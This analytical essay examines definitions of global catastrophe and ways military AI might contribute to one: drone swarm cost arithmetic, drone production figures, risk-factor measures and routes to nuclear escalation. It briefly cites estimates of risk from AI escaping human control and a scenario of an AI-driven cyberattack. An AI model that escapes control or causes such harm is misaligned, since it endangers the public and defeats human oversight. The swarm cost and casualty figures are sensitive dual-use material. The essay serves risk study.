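Three hypothetical events show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a drone attack kills 5,000 people in one city. In the second, a three-year war kills 5 million people in two regions. In the third, a nuclear war and the famine that follows kill 900 million people around the world within a few years.

| Definition | Drone attack, 5,000 deaths | War, 5 million deaths | Nuclear war, 900 million deaths |
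|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | Unclear, but yes if losses reach $10 trillion | Yes |
| Maas and colleagues | No | Enough deaths, but two regions may not be "several" | Yes |
| Chin | No, unless it severely disrupts the global order | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of humanity | No | No | Yes |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, over a billion victims | No | No | No |
| US Act of 2022 | No | A matter of judgement | Yes |
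| California's SB 53 | Only if a frontier model contributed in a listed way | Only if a frontier model contributed in a listed way | Only if a frontier model contributed in a listed way |

The drone attack would be one of the deadliest attacks on a city in decades, but it would not meet any of the thresholds for a global catastrophe. It would cause more than enough deaths to meet the threshold in California's law, but whether it qualifies under that law also depends on the drones' software and who sent them.

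The nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe under some definitions but not others, for a trivial reason. Its 900 million deaths are about 11 per cent of humanity, but fewer than a billion. Turchin and Denkenberger treat the two thresholds as equivalent in their text, describing global catastrophes as killing at least a billion people "or around 10 per cent of the population". Only the column heading in their matrix excludes the war, and they would surely not want it to.

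Definitions differ on whether 5 million deaths make a catastrophe global. Military AI is hardest to classify in this range, because a conventional war could plausibly kill that many people. A researcher who uses the one-tenth test could decline to count such a war as a global catastrophe, while another who uses Chin's definition counts it, even if they agree on every fact about the weapons.

### Why the numbers differ

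Definitions vary in large part because they serve different purposes. People who set research priorities or fund research often want a small category of extreme events that might otherwise get little attention. The funder Open Philanthropy, for instance, has used "global catastrophic risks" for risks destabilising enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction, which brings the term close to existential risk. A war with 5 million deaths would be appalling, but defence ministries and aid agencies already plan for such an event.

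Maas and his co-authors wanted to find out whether particular weapons could cause a global catastrophe. A threshold of one million deaths is low enough to make that question worth asking, and still far above the toll of an ordinary battle. With a threshold of a billion, the answer for most weapons would be obvious.

Disaster planners have less use for a numerical threshold. Before anyone can count the dead, they need to know what might fail, which agencies would respond and how long supplies would last. The broad wording of the US Act suits them because it lets officials study a collapse of the power grid alongside a pandemic without first estimating the deaths from each. The drawback is that two officials could both apply the definition correctly to the 5-million-death war and still reach different conclusions.

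A law that imposes duties on companies has to be more exact, because a developer needs to know in advance which risks it must assess. A low threshold also makes sense. If one company's product killed 60 people, its safety measures would have failed badly, even if the event had no effect on world history. A small incident may also reveal a weakness that could later cause a much larger one. So when an AI developer reports on "catastrophic risk" under California law, the term may refer to something far smaller than a global catastrophe.

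### What a death count leaves out

A death total does not show how quickly people die. A hazard that kills 100,000 people a year for 50 years kills as many as the invented war, but no three-year period has more than 300,000 deaths, so it would fail the test that Maas and colleagues use. A sudden disaster is harder to cope with, but a definition with a short time limit will tend to include war and exclude poverty and pollution, even when they kill as many people.

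Requiring deaths to be geographically widespread raises a similar problem, because five million deaths in one country are as great a loss of life as five million across three continents. The usual reason for the requirement is that when a disaster is confined to one area, unaffected regions can send help and keep trade going. This is a reason to expect a better recovery, but it does not make the deaths matter less.

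Some definitions refer directly to the ability to recover. One counts an event as a global catastrophe if it exceeds the resilience of global civilisation and causes a collapse. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has described a similar idea, in which a catastrophe pushes systems such as food supply or government outside their normal range and the failures spread to other systems. This approach can distinguish between two wars that each kill 5 million people if only one wrecks the ports and power stations on which other countries depend. It is much harder to apply than a death threshold, because nobody knows exactly how much damage global civilisation can absorb.

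Death counts also miss people who are injured, displaced or oppressed, including those living under the worldwide dictatorship discussed earlier. Definitions that include financial loss cover some non-lethal harm, but the same bombardment would reach a $10 trillion threshold much sooner in a group of rich cities than in poor ones, where buildings and businesses have lower market prices. Inflation and economic growth also make a threshold set in 2008 easier to reach every year.

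### Is a fixed number worth having?

The best argument for setting a death threshold is that it makes claims testable. If someone says that autonomous weapons are a global catastrophic risk, a critic can ask how they would kill a million people, how many weapons that would take and how long it would last. Without a threshold, the speaker can switch to a weaker meaning of "catastrophic" when challenged. A threshold also makes it harder to hold different threats to different standards.

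The main argument against a fixed threshold is that any number is arbitrary. One million deaths would qualify and 999,999 would not, though nothing important changes between them. Estimates of deaths in future wars are also far too rough to distinguish such close figures. Turchin and Denkenberger think that for most global risks, researchers can at best estimate the probability to an order of magnitude. Estimates of death tolls are often little better. A threshold could also do harm if funders or officials treated everything below it as unimportant.

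These objections are reasons not to give the threshold too much weight, but they are not a good reason to go without one. A law needs a threshold, and so does a researcher who wants to say whether a weapon could cause a global catastrophe. A ranking of threats is more useful if it gives the estimated range of deaths and then says which thresholds that range crosses. If a war might kill anywhere from 500,000 to 20 million people, a yes-or-no answer about whether it would be a global catastrophe leaves out most of what a government would need to know.

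## Direct causes, risk factors and slow accumulation

A threat can be important without meeting any death threshold itself, because it may make another disaster more likely or leave people less able to survive one. Military AI, climate change and inequality differ most in how directly they cause harm. An autonomous weapon can kill people directly, while an AI system in a nuclear warning centre could help start a war. Climate change destroys crops and homes, but it also strains relations between states. Few people expect inequality to wipe out humanity by itself, and the case for ranking it highly depends on evidence that it contributes to collapse. A ranking of direct causes alone would omit inequality, count only part of the danger from climate change, and probably classify much of the risk from military AI as nuclear war.

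### Ord's measure of a risk factor

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Toby Ord's main example is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explains that we can divide existential risk by direct cause, such as asteroids or supervolcanoes, or ask how much the total risk across all causes would fall if one condition disappeared. Health researchers do something similar when they estimate how much illness, across all diseases, the world would avoid if nobody smoked.

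The size of a factor is therefore a difference between two totals:

Contribution of a factor = existential risk with the factor as it now stands − existential risk with the factor at its minimum

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and he thinks that removing all chance of a great-power war would cut it by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points (1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60). He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1 per cent, so on his figures a diplomat who eases tension between China and the United States may be working on a larger share of existential risk than an astronomer who tracks asteroids. These figures are rough guesses, but they can be compared because they are in the same unit.

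For great-power war, the minimum is no such war. The minimum for military AI is harder to define. It could mean armed forces with no AI, or armed forces that use AI only where it reduces mistakes. If a well-tested system caught false alarms that human operators would miss, removing it would raise the risk. Ord calls a condition that lowers existential risk a "security factor", and some military AI might qualify. Any figure for military AI as a whole would therefore be a net one, and it would mean little unless the analyst specified the alternative being compared.

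A factor's size also depends on the size of the risks it worsens. Ord uses this point against people who worry about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters strike together. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both occur only 1 time in 10,000. He doubts that climate change adds much existential risk by worsening natural pandemics, for instance, because he puts the existential risk from those at only about 1 in 10,000 a century. Suppose, with his illustrative figures, that there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make such a pandemic ten times likelier:

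- Added risk: 1/20 × (10/10,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.0045 per cent

A small proportional increase in a large risk can matter much more. Ord suggests that ordinary climate stress on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI, by about a tenth. He puts the risk from AI that escapes human control at one in ten. If that estimate already includes the increase from climate stress, the stress adds about 0.9 percentage points, or 200 times as much as the pandemic route. Ord's overall guess for climate change as a factor is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for climate change as a direct cause. He concedes that few people have tried to work out the more frightening combinations and says he would welcome the attempt.

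### Why the contributions don't add up

Ord notes that the contributions of different factors need not add up to the total risk, because they overlap. In a hypothetical example, existential catastrophe can come only from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and each catastrophe has only one direct cause. Two factors, AI in early-warning systems and tension between the great powers, affect these risks.

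| Invented case | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors as they now stand | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Early-warning AI at its minimum | 2.5% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Tension at its minimum | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Both at their minimum | 1.5% | 5% | 6.5% |

By Ord's measure, early-warning AI contributes 1.5 percentage points (10 − 8.5) and tension contributes 3 (10 − 7). Reducing both lowers the total by 3.5 points, not 4.5, because some wars require both a faulty system and a tense crisis. Reducing either factor would prevent those wars, so the measure counts their 1 point twice. Once tension is low, early-warning AI adds only half a point.

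Adding risk factors to direct causes counts the same risk twice. If nuclear war carries a risk of 4 per cent and pandemics 6 per cent, the total is 10 per cent. That total already includes the 1.5 points from early-warning AI and the 3 points from tension, so adding them again would wrongly raise it to 14.5 per cent. The AI's 1.5 points, for example, are part of the 4 per cent for nuclear war, because nuclear war is how the AI would do its damage. A ranking can show direct causes and factors side by side, but it should not sum them.

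Overlap between risk factors can also hide a danger. Suppose two rival states have warning systems that would both misread the same satellite signal, and a launch by either state would start the same war. Repairing only one system would barely reduce the risk, so each system seems to contribute almost nothing, even though repairing both would remove the danger. Analysts therefore need to test some factors together as well as separately.

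### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A list of hazards says little about why a society would fail to survive one of them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is the number, scope and nature of the points where the two meet. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could fail in a quake of that strength. Like the Federation of American Scientists' formula, this one can be used as a checklist. People can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, except when the hazard is so extreme that no society could be robust enough to survive it, such as a physics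 experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

Liu and his co-authors sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- **Ontological:** they come with being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food and air.
- **Passive:** people have failed to act, for example by not building a defence against asteroids.
- **Active:** people have acted carelessly, for example by centralising electricity grids that a solar flare could disable.
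- **Intended:** somebody knowingly keeps the weakness for a purpose.

The main military example Liu and colleagues give is an intended vulnerability, the "launch-on-warning" policy. Under this policy, a state prepares to fire its nuclear missiles before incoming ones land, and it relies on warning systems that can be wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that states accept some danger of accidental war for the sake of readiness and deterrence. They quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who held that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. If that is right, better AI could make false alarms rarer, but some of the danger would remain for as long as states kept the policy.

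Military AI can add to all three terms of the formula. A weapon is a hazard, a command staff that can no longer check its software has a vulnerability, and every extra weapon connected to that software increases exposure. Inequality is mainly a vulnerability. Climate change causes hazards such as drought and leaves societies less able to cope with others.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) start from the damage instead. They ask which critical system a scenario would hit, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. They aim to find where different scenarios converge, which helps identify priorities for research and policy. For example, a supervolcano and a nuclear war are very different hazards, but both could darken the sky and ruin harvests, so food reserves would help against either. This scheme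 suits a government that wants to prepare for many disasters at once. It is less useful for deciding how much of the risk to attribute to military AI, because two wars with the same effects would look alike even if software had started only one.

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

All these schemes allow for slow damage, but much of the writing on AI focuses on sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually making societies less resilient, until a triggering event that a healthier society would have survived causes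 a collapse from which they cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI.

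Kasirzadeh names the military as one of three critical subsystems, alongside the economy and politics, but military AI appears late in this scenario. It could fit the accumulative pattern more closely. States might shorten the time for checking an attack warning a little each year. No single change would seem reckless, but officers could eventually have minutes to examine a signal they would once have had an hour to investigate.

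One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered. The case for an accumulative global catastrophe is therefore stronger than the case for an accumulative existential one.

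Critics may also say that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it draws attention to warning signs and critical thresholds, but accepts that the monitoring and simulations still need much development. Until they exist, the scenario is coherent but has no probability estimate. It still supports handling the two kinds of risk differently, with central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks and many sector-level monitors who share data for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks.

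### Tracing the pathways

Other researchers try to trace, step by step, how present-day AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, follow Ord but state explicitly that a risk factor can also work by reducing humanity's ability to respond. This adds little in practice, because a weaker response also makes a permanent loss more likely.

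One of the paper's pathways is military competition. If governments believe, even mistakenly, that they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest more in autonomous weapons. This could increase the chance of armed conflict and divert resources from addressing other dangers. The paper's main point is that none of this requires AI with human-level general intelligence.

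Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say that AI could help people deal with existential risks, and that they have not tried to assess the net effect. Ord's measure depends on the net effect, so their pathways are a reason to suspect that present-day AI is a risk factor, but they don't establish that it is.

Chin maps each pathway from a hazard through an event to its consequences and describes risks along seven dimensions. The two entries relevant to military AI are autonomous weapons, which he lists as a risk similar to cyberattacks, and the international race for AI, which he treats as a separate geopolitical risk.

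| Dimension | Question | Cyberattacks | Geopolitical race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by working or by failing? | By working | Varies |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | One | Varies |
| Linearity | Is the causal chain simple, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Simple | Feedback and cascades |
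| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over? | Stays | Spills over |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or the result of an earlier effect? | Direct | Result of an earlier effect |

"Order" is the dimension of Chin's scheme closest to the distinction between causes and factors, and military AI can be both. The label for reach fits weapons badly, since the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia had no part in operating or building the drone. The geopolitical pathway is also vague, because almost any event could connect its hazard, an unstable international environment, to its consequence, war. Chin gives no probabilities for any pathway, so the scheme can help identify where to intervene but cannot be used to rank the risks.

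### A false alarm that starts a war

Suppose a government's AI early-warning system mistakes sunlight on high clouds for a missile attack. The government launches its missiles, its rival retaliates, smoke from burning cities ruins harvests around the world, and humanity never recovers. In the terms used here, nuclear war is the direct cause of the catastrophe, the false alarm is the trigger, and the system's tendency to produce false alarms is a risk factor. In everyday speech, people would call the false alarm the cause. Unlike the single alarm, the tendency may last for decades, and engineers and officials can reduce it.

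The line between a direct cause and a risk factor is partly a convention. Most victims of a nuclear war would die of hunger, so someone could call famine the direct cause and the war a risk factor. Analysts usually call the war the direct cause because it is the threat that governments recognise and try to prevent. Ord's measure gives the same result either way, since it compares the total risk with and without the faulty system. The label matters when a ranking lists each threat separately, because wars that begin with a false alarm could then be counted under both military AI and nuclear war.

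An investigator who examined only the final hour could not tell whether the catastrophe was decisive or accumulative, because that also depends on the history before the alarm. The catastrophe looks decisive if the same error would have led to war in any year, and accumulative if officers would once have caught the error but years of shorter deadlines and growing trust in the software had removed their chance.

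### Can anything count as a risk factor?

Ord worries that the idea of a risk factor could become too broad. Better education probably helps a society handle danger, so poor education could count as a risk factor, as could corruption, loneliness or bad journalism. In the 80,000 Hours interview, co-host Arden Koehler suggests that people might use the idea to justify whatever work they already wanted to do. Ord agrees, and fears that a field now focused on a few neglected dangers might spread its efforts across problems that almost everyone already considers important.

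A common reply is that a risk factor must have a measurable effect. This excludes little if analysts need only state a number, because even Ord's figures are guesses. Requiring them to say what would change the number would exclude more. Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Economic stagnation, for instance, might leave governments less able to cope with a crisis, but it might also slow the development of dangerous technology.

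Another reply, closer to the approach of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, is to require a specified causal pathway, which rules out vague claims that everything is connected. But pathways are easy to propose, and a chain of ten plausible steps may be unlikely as a whole. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, all ten will occur only about 11 per cent of the time.

The two requirements work better together. Someone who calls early-warning AI a risk factor should be able to say which decision it would change, how often it would give a false alarm, which other safeguards would also have to fail, and how the same chain of events would unfold without AI. Testers could at least estimate the false-alarm rate, even if the later steps remained a matter of judgement. Someone who calls inequality a risk factor should likewise be able to name a mechanism and give some idea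 of how much it changes the outcome.

A factor that passes both tests may still be a poor place to spend money. Ord points out that some factors are so large that almost everything affects them, so one more person or grant will hardly change them. A smaller factor with a clear point of intervention, such as a rule on how officers must confirm a warning before passing it on, could be a better target.

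## Could autonomous weapons alone cause a global catastrophe?

Military AI could cause a global catastrophe most directly if autonomous weapons did the killing themselves. Some researchers and campaigners argue that enough small armed drones could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. That is plausible for an attack on one city, but Maas and colleagues require a million deaths across several regions for a global catastrophe, which would be much harder to reach. In 2023 they judged autonomous weapons unlikely to cause that many deaths in the near future, partly because the world made too few military drones. Production has grown enormously since then.

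### The argument for mass swarms

The idea reached a wide audience in 2017 through *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In the film, tiny drones recognise and kill individual people. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, quotes the film's creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that autonomy alone makes such weapons capable of mass destruction, since nothing limits how many an attacker can send at once.

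The argument has four premises:

- An autonomous drone that can kill one person would be cheap.
- A few people could launch any number of drones, because no drone would need its own pilot.
- Many governments and armed groups could obtain them.
- Defences would stop too few of them to prevent mass killing.

If all four are true, the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can afford.

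Remotely controlled attack drones need human operators, and Kallenborn considers it infeasible to provide one for each drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software that selects the targets would remove this limit. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, add that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start an offensive war, because fewer of the attacker's own people die.

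Drones seem easy to obtain, since they don't require fissile material and Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. But Kallenborn distinguishes a swarm, whose members communicate and adjust to one another, from "drones en masse", which people coordinate or program in advance. Armed groups have used drones en masse, but he knows of none that has built a true swarm, which is much harder.

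Turchin argues in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that high-quality protection from slaughterbots is possible only for a small group of people and for a short time. In a worldwide attack, billions of people would not have this protection.

Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause mass casualties and cannot yet reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He writes that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any casualty threshold. Maas and colleagues reply that the bombs would then be the scarce item. A drone that carries a large bomb is also not especially cheap, so this version of the argument can't rely on its first premise, that drones are cheap.

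Classifying autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction also does not settle whether they could cause a global catastrophe. The Hiroshima bomb was a weapon of mass destruction, but it killed at least 140,000 people, far fewer than a million.

### How many drones it would take

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has estimated the cost of a mass drone attack. According to Maas and colleagues, he estimates that each drone might cost as little as $100, half would succeed, and delivery would double the cost.

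- Drones for each casualty: 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2
- Cost of each casualty: 2 × $100 × 2 = $400
- Cost of 100,000 casualties: 100,000 × $400 = $40 million

The figures for larger attacks come from the same method. The table counts every casualty as a death, which favours the argument, since many casualties would survive. It also shows the cost at $500 a drone, the price that *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* gives for the explosive drones now common in war.

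| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost at $100 a drone | Cost at $500 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | $200 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | $2 billion |
| 10 million | 20 million | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 830 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1.66 billion | $332 billion | $1.66 trillion |

The higher price is probably closer to what an autonomous drone costs today, since the Zaporizhzhia drone's onboard computer alone sells for a few hundred dollars. Mass production could lower prices, and Turchin uses a standard cost model in which making a thousand times as many units cuts the unit price to about a seventh.

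Even at $500 a drone, a large state could afford an attack that killed a million people. But the table uses a 50% success rate for attacks of every size. The rate would probably fall in larger attacks, because the first drones would find the easiest targets and everyone else would then be on their guard.

### Drone production since 2020

Maas and colleagues thought supply would be a serious obstacle. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Killing a million people would take a thousand times as many. The civilian market was much larger, at around 5 million drones in 2020, so they accepted that an attack on this scale might be possible if all commercial production switched to weapons.

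Ukraine alone has since made the forecast obsolete. It mainly produces first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer through an onboard camera. Ukraine's defence minister said in December that the armed forces would receive 3 million of them in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*).

Figures for 2026 are higher but less certain. A deputy defence minister announced a plan for more than 7 million drones of all types, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports that the country's security council put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year across more than 160 companies. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026)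 give a lower forecast of 5 or 6 million aerial and naval drones as the likely total for 2026, up from about 4 million built in 2025.

Officials have a reason to emphasise capacity, since Ukraine is asking its allies for money and says it could make 20 million drones a year with enough funding. But actual deliveries have also risen. The defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

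The figures for Russia and China are much less reliable. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) gives Russian output as 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but this estimate comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is assessing an enemy. The article puts Chinese output at about 2 million, mostly basic civilian models. That is hard to reconcile with worldwide sales of 5 million consumer drones in 2020, because Chinese companies dominate the market. Neither figure shows how many military drones China could make in a war.

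Even on cautious figures for Ukraine, limited drone production is mostly no longer an objection at the threshold of one million deaths. Aguirre's calculation puts the number of drones needed at 2 million, and Ukraine's forces received more small attack drones than that in 2025. At 20 million drones a year, Ukraine could supply enough in a year to kill 10 million people. The objection still holds for killing a tenth of humanity, which would require 1.66 billion drones, or about 200 years of Ukrainian supply at 8 million a year.

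### What the production figures leave unchanged

Most of these drones are not autonomous, so an army with millions of FPV drones still needs many pilots. The premise that a few people could launch any number of drones does not yet hold. True swarms have also been small so far. The US Department of Defense tested a swarm of 103 unarmed drones in 2017, and Kallenborn describes an Indian demonstration with 75. Ukraine and Britain have agreed to develop AI drone swarms together, so this could change.

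The war also gives some reason to doubt the 50 per cent success rate. At that rate, 3 million drones would cause 1.5 million casualties. Ukraine's own count of Russian soldiers killed and wounded in 2025 is well under half that, and its security council attributes only about 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones. This is not a fair test of an attack on civilians, because soldiers take cover, use jammers and shoot back, and pilots often aim at vehicles and equipment. But it shows that a large supply of drones can cause far fewer casualties than Aguirre's calculation implies.

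Getting small drones to distant targets is a further problem. Online.ua reports that drones have given Ukraine a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep along the front, which the defence ministry hopes to extend to 100 kilometres. Some Ukrainian drones have hit targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, but those are long-range models, not the small ones that Ukraine makes by the million. Turchin expects the large craft needed to carry small drones to cost more than the drones, whereas Aguirre budgets the same amount for each.

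The extra cost might not stop a rich state. If delivery cost ten times as much as the drones, an attack that killed a million people would cost $2.2 billion at $100 a drone. But the attacker would also have to bring 2 million drones within range of people in several parts of the world, and doing this unnoticed would be very hard. Maas and colleagues doubt that any terrorist group could manage it. The drones for the largest attack in the table would weigh 166,000 tonnes, even at Turchin's estimate of 100 grams each.

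### Defences

Researchers disagree about how well defences would work. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in a 2017 article that people shouldn't fear slaughterbots, and Kallenborn cites him on the wide range of possible countermeasures, from jamming and lasers to simple nets. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, including Russell and Aguirre, replied that defence is difficult and that states have an incentive to build large drone armies.

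Kallenborn takes a position between the two. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and thinks people have far more ways to stop drones than to stop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But he is uncertain how well these defenses would work against a swarm, and jamming, one of the most common, does little against autonomous drones that don't need a radio link. Civilians would have very little protection.

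A defence can make a large difference even if many drones get through. If it reduced the drones' success rate from 50 to 5 per cent, the attacker would need 20 million drones to kill a million people instead of 2 million. Defending a few cities that well seems feasible for a rich country with some warning. Poorer countries and people outside the defended cities would remain exposed.

### Nuclear weapons as the alternative

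A state that wanted to kill a million people might already have a better weapon than a swarm of autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, excluding the aircraft that carries it, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. At $40 million for 100,000 casualties, swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

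This comparison is fairest for states that already have nuclear weapons. A state without them would have to pay for a nuclear programme and obtain fissile material, and Aguirre argues that swarms would be cheaper and easier to acquire. States without a nuclear arsenal may therefore be the most likely to want a strategic swarm.

Kallenborn thinks swarms could match the destruction and deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but are unlikely to match most other nuclear weapons. It would take about seven attacks as deadly as Hiroshima to reach a million deaths. He also expects swarms to be a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy that believes it can stop a swarm may not fear one. Maas and colleagues therefore expect armed forces to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace them.

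### Turchin's conditions

Turchin, writing in about 2018, asked whether drones could kill all or nearly all of humanity. He concluded that this would take four conditions:

- AI with human-level general intelligence arrives late compared with simpler AI and cheap manufacturing.
- Drones cost less than $1 each.
- Defences fall behind.
- Major powers adopt swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

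He puts the chance that drone swarms will cause human extinction at about 1 per cent, but doesn't say over what period. He thinks they are much more likely to be one of several causes of collapse in a world war.

Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. With a future population of 10 billion and one drone for each person, that leaves $10 a drone, even if every drone succeeds and delivery is free. Maas and colleagues mention Turchin's $1 figure when discussing how cheap drones would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, but it is far too strict for their threshold of a million deaths. On Aguirre's assumptions, $100 billion would buy enough drones to kill 250 million people at $100 a drone, or 50 million at $500. Killing a tenth of humanity within that budget would require the price to fall to about $30 a drone.

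At the one-million threshold, cost is therefore a weak safeguard, and limits on production are no longer a strong one. The remaining obstacles are making the weapons reliably autonomous, delivering them, overcoming defences, and most states' lack of a good reason to build such a force. The first three are partly technical and could weaken. A long war between major powers could quickly give more states a reason to build such a force.

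### Infrastructure, genocide and repression

A drone attack on critical infrastructure could kill many more people than the drones hit directly, for example by interrupting food supplies. Maas and colleagues think such an attack could cause a regional or even global disaster. But attackers could often do the same damage with other weapons, and it is unclear whether the deaths would reach a million.

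Genocide within one country is more troubling because several of the obstacles largely disappear. A government that controls the territory doesn't have to move drones across the world, and its victims have no air defences. Kallenborn warns that states might use software to select people by visible ethnic markers, and the Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* raises the same danger. Such software would make many mistakes, but a government willing to commit genocide might not care.

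Past genocides required many participants but not advanced weapons. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people needed, leaving fewer who could refuse. A million deaths in one country would not be a global catastrophe under the definition Maas and colleagues use, but they list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research.

Repression could also do lasting harm with relatively few deaths, as in the earlier example of a worldwide dictatorship that automated weapons keep in power. A repressive government would need only enough drones to make resistance look hopeless, which may be far fewer than it would need to kill a million people.

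## How military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

The strongest case for ranking military AI high does not depend on what drones or other AI-guided weapons could destroy by themselves. States already own nuclear weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and AI might make their use more likely. The argument has three premises:

- AI in or around nuclear forces makes nuclear use likelier.
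- Nuclear use could grow into a large exchange.
- A large exchange would be a global catastrophe, and perhaps an existential one.

If all three are true, military AI is a risk factor for nuclear war. The size of its contribution is a product:

Added risk = added chance of nuclear use × chance that this use becomes a large exchange × chance that a large exchange crosses the chosen threshold

If any one of these is very low, the whole contribution is small. Maas and colleagues doubted that drone swarms could soon kill a million people, but they thought military AI had significantly more potential to cause a global catastrophe by raising the risk of nuclear war.

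### Six routes to nuclear use

A nuclear war could start on purpose or by mistake. Maas and colleagues use a typology by the scholar James Johnson, in which escalation is intentional when a government knowingly chooses it, for example because it believes it can destroy its enemy's missiles first. Unintentional escalation is inadvertent when leaders act on wrong information, catalytic when a third party provokes a war between two others, and accidental when weapons go off without a deliberate and properly informed decision. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could contribute to escalation.

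Military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war most directly if states let software authorise a launch or draw up target lists that nobody checks. The Soviet Union came close to this in the late Cold War with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once officials had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Some American commentators have called for an AI version. In 2023, however, Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launch decisions. Engineers also had too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train the software well.

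AI could also speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to notice an error. This might happen even before anyone deploys it, because a government that believes its rival's AI can find and strike targets within minutes may rush its decisions, even if the belief is false.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) studied how decision-support systems with no formal link to nuclear weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war. These systems may describe a situation, predict what will happen next, or recommend a response. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because that depends on physics. It is much worse at inferring what an enemy intends, which is often what leaders most need to know in a crisis. Officers may not have time to check its output, and with the most opaque systems they may not be able to. SIPRI concludes that the main danger is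 that people will no longer be in a position to exercise judgement, rather than that machines will replace them in the process.

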